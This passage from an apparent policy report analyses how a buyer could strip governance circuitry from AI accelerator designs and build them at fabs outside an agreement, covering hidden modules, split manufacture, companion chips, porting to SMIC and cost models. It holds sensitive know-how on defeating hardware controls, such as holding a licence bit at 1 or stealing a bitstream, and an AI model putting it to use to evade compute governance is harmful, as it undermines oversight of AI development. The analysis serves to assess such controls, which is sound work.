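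Han and colleagues also hid eighteen adders in a circuit that blurs images. When they replaced the adders with approximate copies, the circuit produced a picture similar to the correct one. As with locking, control logic is better to hide than arithmetic because it tolerates fewer errors. These attacks also need a working chip and assume that the attacker can set the hidden region's inputs and read its outputs directly.

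### Writing a substitute

Most of these studies measure how hard it is to recover the original function, but a buyer only needs a function that works. The solver used by Das and colleagues took more than two hours to recover a two-bit adder, but an engineer who guessed from the connections that an adder was missing could write one in a minute. A replacement for a hidden scheduler doesn't have to schedule tasks the same way as the original, as long as the rest of the chip and its software work with it.

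The rewriting ceiling from the discussion of entanglement therefore also applies here, but it is higher because the engineers no longer have a copy of the original module to simulate. The surrounding source code still shows the name and width of every signal that enters or leaves the blank region, and how the neighbouring circuits use it. This is probably enough to replace a multiplier or a routing switch, but for a memory controller the engineers would also need documentation or long experiments on a working chip. They could build the substitute from ordinary gates, which would make it smaller and faster than the original embedded FPGA.

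They could avoid that work by stealing the bitstream. One copy is enough, because the same bitstream normally works in every chip. It can also be short enough for an employee to copy out by hand: the one for the 5 × 5 grid has 4,184 bits, or 1,046 hexadecimal digits.

Like locking, redaction does little against theft from the original designer. According to Bhandari and colleagues, designers typically choose what to hide after designing it, so the company's servers still hold the module's ordinary source code. To keep the module from a thief at the design company, someone else would have to write and store it.

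### Splitting the layers between two fabs

A fab makes a chip's transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring on top. In split manufacture, an advanced fab makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second, trusted fab adds the rest. The first fab never receives the drawing of the upper wiring. Perez (2023), in *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits*, traces the idea to a paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities prepared around 2006 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers have since made test chips this way with almost no faults and a performance loss of roughly 5%.

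The two fabs need compatible processes because the second fab's lowest contacts must land on wires that the first fab left exposed. If a contact is *v* wide and needs a margin *m* on each side, the exposed wire must be at least *v* + 2*m* wide, and advanced processes add more complicated rules. Memory blocks can use four or five wiring layers, so splitting the chip below that level means redesigning them. Perez found no company that offered split manufacture as a service and thought one was unlikely to appear soon.

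An attacker at the first fab can guess some of the missing wiring, because design software tends to place connected gates close together. The first published attack, in 2013, used this pattern to recover an average of 96% of the missing connections, but the largest circuit tested had only about 3,500 gates. In 2019, researchers trained a neural network to do the same. With three wiring layers visible, it recovered 72% of the missing connections in a circuit of 3,513 gates and 24% in one of 94,249. With only one layer visible, it recovered 11% in the smaller circuit and 5% in the larger one.

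Designers can make guessing harder by moving revealing wires to the upper layers. In one test on the smaller circuit, this reduced an attacker's success rate from 98% to zero but increased area by 17% and power by 9%.

Attackers with a working chip did much better. Two studies from 2019 represented each missing connection as a choice controlled by an unknown key, then used a SAT solver to find the key. They recovered circuits that behaved exactly like the originals, including the one with 94,249 gates. Attackers can buy working accelerators, so these results are more relevant, but nobody has shown that the method works on a circuit the size of an accelerator.

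Split manufacture protects only against a leak from the first fab. A thief who has the designer's files doesn't have to guess the missing wiring. Perez argues that there is virtually no reason to split a chip if the attacker has the complete netlist, and that an insider who can steal the netlist could probably steal the full layout too. With either the netlist or the layout, a buyer can have every layer redrawn for one non-participating fab.

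Splitting the design into separate dies, the pieces of silicon inside a package, hides more from each fab than withholding some of the wires, because each fab then lacks whole functions. But if one company designs all the dies, a thief can still steal the whole design from that company.

### A companion chip that does necessary work

A companion chip can keep part of the design from the accelerator's own designer. Every accelerator needs a companion chip, which a different organisation designs and only a certified fab makes. Someone who steals all the accelerator's design files therefore still lacks the companion chip.

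This works only if the companion does something the accelerator needs. If the companion only checks a licence and sends back a single bit, *g*, the engineers can hold *g* at 1, just as they could if the check were on the same chip. Stronger cryptography in the companion doesn't prevent this.

A functional companion returns data that the accelerator uses. The accelerator computes f(*x*, h(*x*)), where h is the companion's function, instead of f(*x*, *g*). The correct reply depends on *x*, so the engineers can't replace it with a constant. They have to obtain real companions or make something that does the same job.

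Some functional companions would be easy to replace. If the companion only decided where in memory to store each block of data, an engineer could replace it with a small circuit, because any consistent arrangement would work. A network controller does more complicated work, but buyers can already get one from another company.

The companion should therefore do something that is hard to design or manufacture. High-bandwidth memory is an existing example. Its function is no secret, but few companies can make it, and an accelerator for large AI models is of little use without it. Someone editing the accelerator's files could not remove a licence check inside the memory stack, but they could buy memory from a maker outside the rules.

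A new companion made on an older process would be cheaper for honest buyers, but it would also be easier to manufacture, so more fabs outside the rules could make a substitute.

A stolen key or bitstream can be reused, but the buyer needs a new companion for every chip. Suppose a smuggled companion costs *c*, designing a substitute costs *C*, and making each substitute costs *m*. The substitute is cheaper if the buyer needs more than *C*/(*c* − *m*) chips. If the design costs $100 million, a smuggled companion $1,100 and each substitute $100 (illustrative figures), the threshold is 100,000 chips. A buyer who needs fewer would spend less by smuggling companions, and the certified fab might notice the extra orders.

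The accelerator's designer also has to test the two chips together. An accurate software model of the companion would make this easy, but the model would contain h, and a thief could copy it along with the design files. The companion's maker could instead supply finished chips for testing, but this would be slower and more awkward because an emulated accelerator runs far below the speed the companion is designed for.

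A strong dependence also takes longer to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that governance hardware built into accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Parts that a government could add to existing accelerators would arrive sooner, but Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find them easier to separate from the accelerator. An accelerator that already works without a companion can't depend on one, so a functional companion would have to wait for a new accelerator design.

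### What a licensor can hold back

A licensor could supply the accelerator only as hard IP, a finished layout for one participating fab's process. A licensee who wanted to use another fab would then have to recover the netlist and redraw the chip. The NSA found that suppliers of embedded FPGAs could move their own products to a new process in three to twelve months. Those suppliers had all the source files and a regular, repetitive design, so moving an accelerator without the source would probably take considerably longer.

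A complete layout still contains every gate. To hide a block's gates, the licensor can instead deliver just an outline of the block, which the fab fills in. The NSA advises chip designers not to accept embedded FPGAs in this form, especially on advanced processes. These processes often divide one layer of the chip between two masks, which is harder to do correctly around a block that the designers can't see into. Without the full layout, the designers may also not discover violations of the fab's rules until they are expensive to fix. A licensee would therefore have good technical reasons to refuse an outline, even if it didn't intend to remove anything.

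The licensor could also withhold some modules. In the Hygon deal, the joint venture that held AMD's processor design gave Hygon floorplans but no RTL. For an accelerator, the licensor could deliver readable source for the arithmetic units, which a licensee could easily rewrite anyway, and withhold the memory controllers, on-chip network and instruction scheduler. A participating fab would insert them, or the licensor would supply them as a bitstream or a companion chip. Withholding only the governance block would achieve nothing, because a licensee who wants an ungoverned chip has no use for it.

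The licensee still has to simulate the complete chip, so it needs a model of each withheld module. But the licensee can also use an accurate model to learn how a substitute should behave and to test one. The licensor could keep the models on its own servers and let the licensee run simulations there. It could then watch for unusual requests, such as thousands of tests of one withheld module, but the licensee would have to reveal its unfinished designs to the licensor.

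Partial delivery doesn't prevent theft from the licensor's own servers, which store the withheld modules with the rest of the source. To reduce that risk, the licensor could buy the most important modules from other companies without receiving their source code, as chip companies already do with some memories and high-speed links. A thief would then have to steal from several companies or write the missing modules.

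## Making the altered chip at another fab

A buyer who has removed the governance block still needs a non-participating fab to make the chip. A layout drawn for one fab's process almost never works at another, so engineers have to port the design by redrawing it for the new process. For most buyers, this will be a bigger job than removing the block.

### Why a layout does not transfer

A layout fixes the position of every transistor and wire to within about a nanometre, and each process allows only certain positions. Two processes can have similar specifications and still differ in nearly all the positions they allow. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) provides a good example. STEEL, the teardown laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cut open two phone chips. One was Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker,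 makes on its N+3 process. The other was a budget MediaTek chip, which TSMC makes on its N6 process. Both processes are refined versions of 7-nanometre technology. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 fits 107.7 million.

| Feature | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 240 nm | 228 nm |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Spacing of fins (the silicon ridges that carry current) | 34 nm | 30–32 nm |
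| Spacing of wires in the lowest metal layer, M0 | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Spacing in the next layer, M1 | 57 nm | 38 nm |
| Spacing in M3 | about 40 nm | 44 nm |
| Electrical contact to the gate | beside the active transistor | directly above it |
| Cell libraries | a dense one and a fast one | only a dense one found |

The M1 layer alone would make an N6 layout unusable at SMIC. Suppose the layout has vertical wires at 0, 57 and 114 nanometres. SMIC's N+3 process has tracks for wires at 0, 38, 76 and 114, so the middle wire falls halfway between two tracks. Shrinking the whole layout wouldn't help. A 5% reduction would give the cells the right height but put the gates 54 nanometres apart, when N+3 needs 57.

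The tracks are rigid partly because of how SMIC prints them. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for some layers of N6, but export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To get finer lines, the fab coats both sides of each printed line, then removes the original and keeps the coatings, which halves the spacing to 40 nanometres. Repeating the process quarters the original spacing. N+3 needs this second round for its M0 wires, and also uses it to turn lines printed 128 nanometres apart into fins with a spacing of 32. This method produces regular rows of lines, so a designer can't place a wire wherever an old layout has one.

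On-chip memory has its own specialised rules. Each fab draws its memory cells by hand to make them as small as possible, and a designer cannot reproduce them at another fab. This matters a lot for accelerators because they contain a great deal of memory. Huawei's original Ascend 910 had 84 megabytes, according to the chip analysts TechInsights.

Even a layout that obeyed the new drawing rules would probably fail electrically. N6's fast cells have three fins per transistor instead of two. They drive signals harder, so designers use them on the slowest paths. STEEL Team and colleagues found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030. A path that relied on three-fin cells would be too slow with two-fin cells without further changes. The two processes may also need different voltages, which would affect the wiring that distributes power across the chip.

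### A port step by step

The engineers first generate a new netlist. If they have the source code (RTL), they run synthesis again with the new fab's cell library. This mostly takes computer time, though they may need several runs to find good settings. If they have only the old netlist, they can replace each cell with one that does the same thing. But the old netlist also contains many buffers and oversized cells that were needed only for the old process, and the engineers have to remove these before the software can choose new ones.

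Next they replace the hard IP. The new fab or one of its suppliers usually offers a memory compiler, a program that draws a memory block of a requested size. The sizes that work best may differ from the old ones, as they did even when Huawei moved from one SMIC process to the next. Each section of the largest processor cache had 16 blocks of 128 kilobytes and 16 of 32 kilobytes in the Kirin 9020, but has 48 blocks of 64 kilobytes in the Kirin 9030.

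Clock circuits and high-speed links are harder to replace because they are partly analogue. A clock circuit might multiply a 25-megahertz reference by 60 to produce a 1.5-gigahertz clock, and the clock's steadiness depends on the exact electrical behaviour of the circuit's transistors. Engineers can't translate such a circuit gate by gate, so they have to license a version that already works on the new process, or design one and probably make a test chip to check it. The same applies to the interface between the accelerator and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

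The type of memory may have to change too. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, half as much as the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used a slower kind of memory because Chinese companies could not yet make enough HBM. A buyer who also had to switch to slower memory would need a different memory controller and interface, and would therefore have to change the chip's source code.

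The engineers then place the cells, connect them and check the timing. Suppose the slowest path took 600 picoseconds on the old process, which allows a clock of 1.67 gigahertz, and the new process is 25% slower. The path now takes 750 picoseconds and the clock falls to 1.33 gigahertz. The engineers can accept the slower clock or split the path in two with an extra register. Splitting it delays the result by one clock cycle, so they also have to adjust the circuits that use the result and test the changes. They also have to redesign the power wiring and check that the chip won't overheat.

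Before tape-out, software checks that the layout obeys the new fab's rules and matches the netlist, and that the netlist still matches the source code. The engineers can reuse many of the functional tests because the chip's logic is mostly unchanged, but they have to test every replaced memory, link and clock circuit together with the circuits around it. They then pay for a full set of masks and wait months for the first wafers.

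All these steps require design software that supports the new process. Western suppliers cannot sell this software to Huawei, but STEEL Team and colleagues point out that Huawei has shipped several phone chips on N+2 and N+3 using Chinese design tools. A buyer with the Chinese government's support could presumably use those tools too. Anyone else would need both the tools and SMIC's process design kit.

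### When the chip no longer fits

Modern accelerators are made on denser processes than SMIC has, so porting them to SMIC also makes them larger. Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres on a TSMC process from the 5-nanometre family. By the measure STEEL uses, TSMC's N5 fits about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. If every part of the H100 grew in proportion, it would cover about 990 square millimetres on N+3, but chipmaking machines can't print a single die much larger than 850.

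The engineers would therefore have to leave out about a seventh of the chip or split it between two dies. Leaving out some of the 144 cores is easier, since the cores are identical. Splitting the chip requires a fast connection between the dies, which the original did not have. Newer designs would be harder to port. Nvidia's Rubin already has two compute dies close to the maximum size, and it uses TSMC's N3P process, which is about twice as dense as N+3, so a complete port would need about four dies.

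Large dies also waste more silicon. If defects land at random with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same calculation, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would. A standard wafer has room for about 65 of the large dies or 140 of the small ones, so it would yield about eight working large dies or 25 working pairs of small ones. Dividing an H100-sized chip into two dies could therefore triple the number of working chips per wafer, if the factory tests the dies before packaging them.

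Actual accelerator yields are higher than this, because a maker can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. But the 70% was an assumption. SMIC does not publish its yields, so a buyer would learn the real number only after paying for masks and wafers.

### What a port costs

Companies rarely publish the cost of a port. The most widely quoted figures, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), are for complete new designs. IBS put the cost at about $217 million for a 7-nanometre chip, $416 million at 5 nanometres and $590 million at 3. The 7- and 5-nanometre figures are about a quarter lower than the firm's 2018 estimates of $298 million and $542 million.

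These estimates cover architecture, software and verification for a large new product. Someone porting a finished design mainly pays for physical design, new hard IP, part of the verification and the first chips. The table is based on a guess that these make up between a third and a half of the total. The mask prices are rough figures that circulate in the industry, because fabs keep their real prices confidential.

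| Process | New design (later IBS estimate) | Port, at a third to a half of that | Full mask set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | $217 million | $70–110 million | $10–15 million |
| 5 nm | $416 million | $140–210 million | $15–25 million |
| 3 nm | $590 million | $200–300 million | $30–40 million |

Many engineers consider the IBS figures too high for a typical chip. Hygon's accounts support that view, since it spent less than $500 million on several processors and an AI accelerator, but some of that work probably used older and cheaper processes. Chinese salaries are lower than American ones, and AI design tools may have reduced the labour since IBS made its estimates.

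SMIC's mask prices could be higher or lower. Printing fine lines without EUV takes more masks, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* lists higher cost and greater yield risk among the drawbacks of N+3. But a state that wanted the chips could order SMIC to make them at a loss.

For a buyer using SMIC, only the 7-nanometre row applies at present. But an accelerator that Nvidia designed for 3 nanometres has far more circuitry to redraw than a typical 7-nanometre chip, so porting it could easily cost more than $110 million.

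Estimates of the time needed also vary widely. Embedded FPGA suppliers need three to twelve months, but an accelerator would probably take longer. Huawei's experience after it lost access to TSMC is a better guide to what a buyer would face.

### Huawei after TSMC

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in late 2020, when American export controls took effect. Huawei had the complete source code for its Ascend accelerators and the engineers who wrote it. Even so, it needed at least two years to redesign the Ascend 910 and have it made in China, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

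The original Ascend 910 had 32 AI cores. The Chinese-made version, the 910B, had fewer, although the cores were very similar. CSET thought the 910B had fewer cores because of SMIC's low yields or limited capacity. Huawei might have kept a similar die and switched off the faulty cores, or used a smaller die to fit more on each wafer.

Photographs show that the 910B's die is considerably larger than the original 910's, so the smaller-die explanation is unlikely. Tom's Hardware concluded that SMIC's process was probably much less dense than TSMC's, but the difference in density may not fully explain the larger die. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two compute dies at about 665 square millimetres, compared with 456 for the original Ascend 910, and a teardown found that TSMC had made the dies in a 910C. If that design grew by nearly half even at TSMC, Huawei must have changed the circuits as well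 as the process.

The yield is also in dispute. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) relayed a Korean report that only about a fifth of SMIC's 910B chips worked after more than half a year of mass production, and that equipment often broke down. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted this and guessed that a fifth were perfect, while many of the others worked at lower performance. That guess fits the formula above, which gives about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies with no defects at the defect density in Epoch AI's example. Huawei then shrank each compute die to about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

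SMIC could make so few chips that Huawei kept finding ways to use TSMC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They credit this stock with sustaining Huawei's shipments of about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A buyer whose design lacked the mandated circuitry could also try ordering chips from a participating fab through a front company. But the fab would then have the design, and an agreement would presumably require it to check for the circuitry.

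The Kirin phone chips took even longer to return. TSMC made the Kirin 9000 on its N5 process in 2020, and the Kirin 9000S appeared on SMIC's N+2 process in late 2023. In the meantime, Huawei used Qualcomm chips in its best phones. N+2 is roughly a third less dense than N5, judging by the cell sizes STEEL Team and colleagues measured. Huawei reduced the chip's AI unit from three cores to two, probably to save space, and used its own processor and graphics cores. Huawei therefore spent part of the three years on new designs and part waiting for SMIC to develop the process.

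Huawei's Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster on integer arithmetic and uses one watt. Apple has both a better manufacturing process and better core designs, so it is difficult to tell how much of the gap comes from each. A buyer with Nvidia's source code would have some of the world's best accelerator circuits and would be held back only by the manufacturing process.

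Huawei's phones show that a company can produce chips in large numbers on SMIC's processes. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that shipments since 2023 passed 100 million in October 2026. But phone chips are small, so SMIC can accept a defect density on them that would ruin most accelerator-sized dies.

### Tesla's AI5 at two fabs

Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving cars, is an example of porting a design under nearly ideal conditions. Tesla has all the source code, and both TSMC and Samsung want to make the chip. Their versions will still differ slightly because they "translate designs to physical form differently", as Elon Musk wrote in April 2026. In *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, Nam (2026) reports that Samsung had to fit the design to its own process, and that a Samsung engineer announced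 the tape-out of a 2-nanometre version in July. TSMC's version uses a 3-nanometre process.

Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reports that Samsung's tape-out came several months after TSMC's. That gap probably understates the work involved, because Samsung must have begun much earlier, perhaps with a version for a different process. Musk had already shown a prototype with a marking that, according to Nam, means it was made in Korea in late March.

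Neither version is in volume production, so nobody can yet compare their speed or yield. Tesla is aiming for mid-2027, but a shortage of 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC could delay large-scale use in cars until 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*). A well-run port between cooperative fabs might therefore take less time than getting enough wafers afterwards.

A buyer with a stolen accelerator design would have neither the original engineers nor suppliers who can openly support the work. With full source code and an experienced team, the buyer could plausibly go from files to working chips in one to two years. Huawei took longer with the Ascend, but SMIC's 7-nanometre processes were new then and are now in mass production.

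### What fabs outside an agreement can make in late 2026

If an agreement covered the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, nearly all the advanced fabs outside it would be in China. SMIC is by far the most important company operating them. Its best process in mass production is N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found to be significantly less miniaturised than the leading 5-nanometre processes.

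SMIC's next process, N+4, could roughly match the density of TSMC's N5. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can go beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, since China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. TSMC is improving too, so its best process will probably remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

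Estimates of Chinese output differ by a factor of about three. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who told the newspaper Nikkei that China as a whole made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and hoped to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because one measures installed capacity and the other actual production. The lower figure is newer and fits better with the shortage Chinese chip companies describe.

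That shortage is severe. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider the lack of capacity a more immediate problem for these companies than designing chips. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity across all processes in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices.

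Other fabs are starting to add capacity. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now make 7-nanometre chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

A buyer with government support could still get enough wafers for a fairly large project. At 25 two-die accelerators per wafer, as in the earlier example, 100,000 accelerators would need 4,000 wafers, which is a fifth of one month's production by the lower estimate. A private buyer would have to outbid fifteen chip companies, most of which have some claim to official support.

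Memory may be harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, and that China will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM that year. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 100,000 ported copies would need about a third of the Chinese-made supply. Most of the stockpile is an older type that would not suit the H100's memory interface. However, the engineers have to replace that interface anyway and could choose one that accepts the older type, though this would lower the bandwidth.

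### How little stripping adds to a port

Let *P* be the cost of porting the original accelerator with its governance block intact, and *R* the cost of removing the block and testing the change. The block itself would also have needed porting, which would have cost *S*. The total is then

*P* + *R* − *S*

Some governance functions depend on the manufacturing process, which increases the saving, *S*, from leaving them out. Ring-oscillator random-number generators, the antifuses that store keys or counters, and detectors for voltage attacks all need redrawing for a new fab, and some need test chips. If porting the chip costs $100 million, removing the governance block costs $5 million and porting the block would cost $1 million (illustrative figures), stripping raises the total by only 4%.

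Porting the chip to another fab already requires much of the work that would make removing the governance circuitry expensive on its own. The engineers have to redo placement, timing and power, build new scan chains for the factory's tests, buy every mask, and debug the first chips. Debugging may reveal faults from the removal alongside faults from the port, and a single new set of masks can correct them all. But the engineers may confuse the two kinds of fault. If the chip hangs at start-up, they won't know at first whether the cause is a new clock circuit or a missing reply from the governance block.

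Entanglement could still raise *R*, because a port changes the physical design but leaves most of the source code alone. Engineers can port a memory scheduler without understanding it, but they have to understand it to separate it from a licence check. If this raised *R* from $5 million to $30 million, few buyers who can pay $100 million for a port would give up because of the extra $25 million. The added risk of a failed tape-out may deter them more.

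Porting a chip design to another fab leaves its logic locking intact. Software can translate a locked netlist into the new fab's cells without unlocking it, but the resulting chips will need the same key as the originals.

Porting the chip is by far the hardest for someone who has only its layout. They have to recover the netlist from a drawing with tens of billions of transistors, and the drawings of the memories, links and clock circuits are almost useless at the new fab. They also lack the timing constraints, the files that specify how soon each signal must arrive and which paths timing checks can ignore. When a path is too slow on the new process, an engineer with the source code can see what the circuit does and rearrange it, but someone with a netlist without meaningful names first has to work out what the circuit does.

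### Fabs with a compatible process

A layout becomes far more valuable if the buyer can find a fab with nearly the same process. Fabs with a common owner often run identical processes so that customers can move between them. Separate companies rarely do, but STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. If Hua Hong copies them closely enough, it could print a layout drawn for SMIC with few changes.

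This would matter if the agreement included SMIC but not Hua Hong, which is unlikely while both answer to the same government. A more plausible case is a whole country joining the agreement and later leaving it. Its fabs would already have the process, the hard IP and the masks for every governed chip they had been making, so engineers would not have to port the design to another process. Holding a licence signal at 1 might require only a wiring change, which would take a few new masks instead of dozens.

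Process secrets like those in the TSMC case could help another fab bring its process closer to the original, but the fab would have to match almost every dimension and electrical property to reuse the chip's layouts. As the comparison between N+3 and N6 shows, two processes can have almost equal density and still differ widely. A thief would probably find it easier to port the chip to the other fab's process.

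With a compatible fab, *P* falls almost to zero and *R* makes up most of the engineering cost. An entangled governance block or a well-protected key would then matter much more to the buyer than to one who has to redraw the whole chip anyway.

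## What the operation costs beside the alternatives

A governance block deters a buyer only to the extent that it raises the price of a copied chip, and only if the buyer has no cheaper source of ungoverned computing. Nobody has published a figure for this price increase on a modern accelerator, so any estimate must rest largely on assumptions. Some conclusions hold across most of the plausible range of assumed values, while others depend on one or two of them.

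### Adding up the stages

Suppose a buyer wants *N* working accelerators. The total cost is

*C* = *A* + *P* + *M* + *G* + *Nc*

where *A* is the cost of acquiring the design files, *P* the cost of porting, *M* the cost of masks, and *c* the cost of making one working chip. *G* is everything the governance block adds: finding it, editing the design, verifying the edit, and *rK*, where *r* is the extra chance that the edit ruins the first chips and *K* is the cost of another attempt. Someone copying an accelerator without a governance block would pay everything except *G*.

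Yield affects *c*. If a wafer costs *W* and gives *w* working accelerators, the silicon in each costs *W*/*w*, and memory, packaging and testing together add more than that. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the B200's memory at $2,900, its packaging at $1,100 and its logic die at less than 15% of the total. At the same price per gigabyte, the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would cost about $1,200.

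In the example below, a buyer with the full source code for an H100-sized accelerator splits the design over two dies and ports it to SMIC's N+3 process. The buyer wants 100,000 accelerators. The porting and mask figures come from the rough ranges given earlier for 7-nanometre chips, with a higher upper limit for porting because an accelerator has more circuitry than a typical chip. The other figures are assumptions. Costs are in millions of dollars.

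| Cost | Low | Middle | High | Due to the governance block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the design | 1 | 10 | 50 | No |
| Porting | 70 | 110 | 200 | No |
| Two full sets of masks | 20 | 25 | 30 | No |
| Making 100,000 working chips | 175 | 310 | 600 | No |
| Finding the block and what depends on it | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| Editing or rewriting | 0.5 | 7 | 80 | Yes |
| Verifying the edit | 3 | 25 | 120 | Yes |
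| Added risk of a failed attempt | 1 | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| **Total** | **271** | **505** | **1,130** | |
| **Share due to the block** | **2%** | **10%** | **22%** | |

In the middle column, a wafer costs $15,000 and yields 25 working accelerators, so each costs $600 for silicon, plus $2,500 for memory, packaging and testing. The edit adds a 25% chance of needing another attempt, which would cost $60 million.

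Verification is the largest governance cost in every column. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consultancy IBS attributed $154 million of that sum, or 21%, to verification. The same share of IBS's estimates for older processes would be about $46 million at 7 nanometres and $125 million at 3. The middle column's figure for checking the edit is therefore about half the estimated cost of verifying a new 7-nanometre chip, and the high column's is nearly the full estimated cost of verifying a new 3-nanometre one. The high figure would be reasonable only for a chip whose designers had tied the licence check to most of the control logic.

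### Which assumptions change the answer

The buyer pays *G* only once, so a $50 million removal adds $100 to each of 500,000 chips but $50,000 to each of 1,000.

| | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate block, *G* = $5 million | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | $10 |
| Partly entangled, *G* = $50 million | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Heavily entangled, *G* = $250 million | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
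| All other costs per chip (middle case) | $148,100 | $17,600 | $4,550 | $3,390 |

The bottom row shows why a small production run is a poor test of the governance block. A buyer who wants 1,000 chips would pay about $148,000 for each even if removing the block cost nothing, and that price already makes the project hopeless. Removal adds more than that only if the block is heavily entangled with the rest of the design.

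Yield affects the total cost more than moderate entanglement between the governance block and the rest of the chip does. If each wafer gave five working accelerators instead of 25, the silicon in each would cost $3,000 instead of $600. That would add $240 million to the cost of 100,000 chips, nearly five times the middle estimate for removing the block.

How much the governance block deters a buyer depends most on whether the buyer has to port the design. If a fab already makes the governed chip when its country leaves the agreement, the buyer pays perhaps $15 million for the files and a few changed masks, instead of $145 million for the files, porting and full mask sets. For 10,000 chips, removing a partly entangled block would make up just over half of the total cost without porting, compared with 22% with it.

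### Designing a new accelerator

Instead of copying a stolen design, a buyer could pay for a new one without a governance block. IBS estimates that designing a 7-nanometre chip costs $217 million. In the middle case, acquiring and porting a stolen design costs $120 million, so copying saves $97 million before the cost of removing the governance circuitry. Spending $50 million on removal would cut the saving to $47 million, and the new design would be cheaper if removal cost more than $97 million.

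Like the rewriting ceiling, this limits what entanglement can achieve. A designer who raises *G* to $250 million adds much less than that to the cost of ungoverned chips, because the buyer will switch to an independent design at a much lower figure. The buyer then gets a different ungoverned chip, probably a somewhat worse one.

The limit is lower for experienced chip companies. The IBS figures are maximum design costs, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, and TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the $725 million estimate assumes a company with no existing intellectual property. If a company like Huawei could reuse enough of its own circuits to design a new accelerator for $150 million, copying would save only $30 million, which is less than the added cost of dealing with a partly entangled block.

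A new design also takes less time than it used to. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts the usual cost at more than $400 million and the usual time at 18 to 36 months, for teams of hundreds who typically start from an existing design. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its first accelerator, Jalapeño, had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that engineering samples were running AI models in the lab at their intended speed and power. With a few more months for manufacture, the total is near the lower end of the one to two years a well-equipped buyer might need to port a stolen design. OpenAI had unusual advantages, though. Its partner Broadcom supplied the chip implementation and networking, and OpenAI knew exactly which models the chip had to run.

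### Cheaper engineering for both

OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up parts of Jalapeño's design. Smaller projects have used AI for more of the design work. *Redwood* (2026) describes an AI system that took under two weeks to design an accelerator from a specification by two architects at Architect Labs. The work included the source code, tests, formal proofs, firmware and software kernels. The tests for every block reached 95% coverage of the code and situations that the tools counted. When the architects changed the specification, the system verified and redeployed the new version in less than 48 hours.

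A version of Redwood on an FPGA runs language models with several billion parameters. Architect Labs projects that the full design, made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at about half the power. This may overstate Redwood's advantage, because it compares projected figures for Redwood with measured figures for the Jetson.

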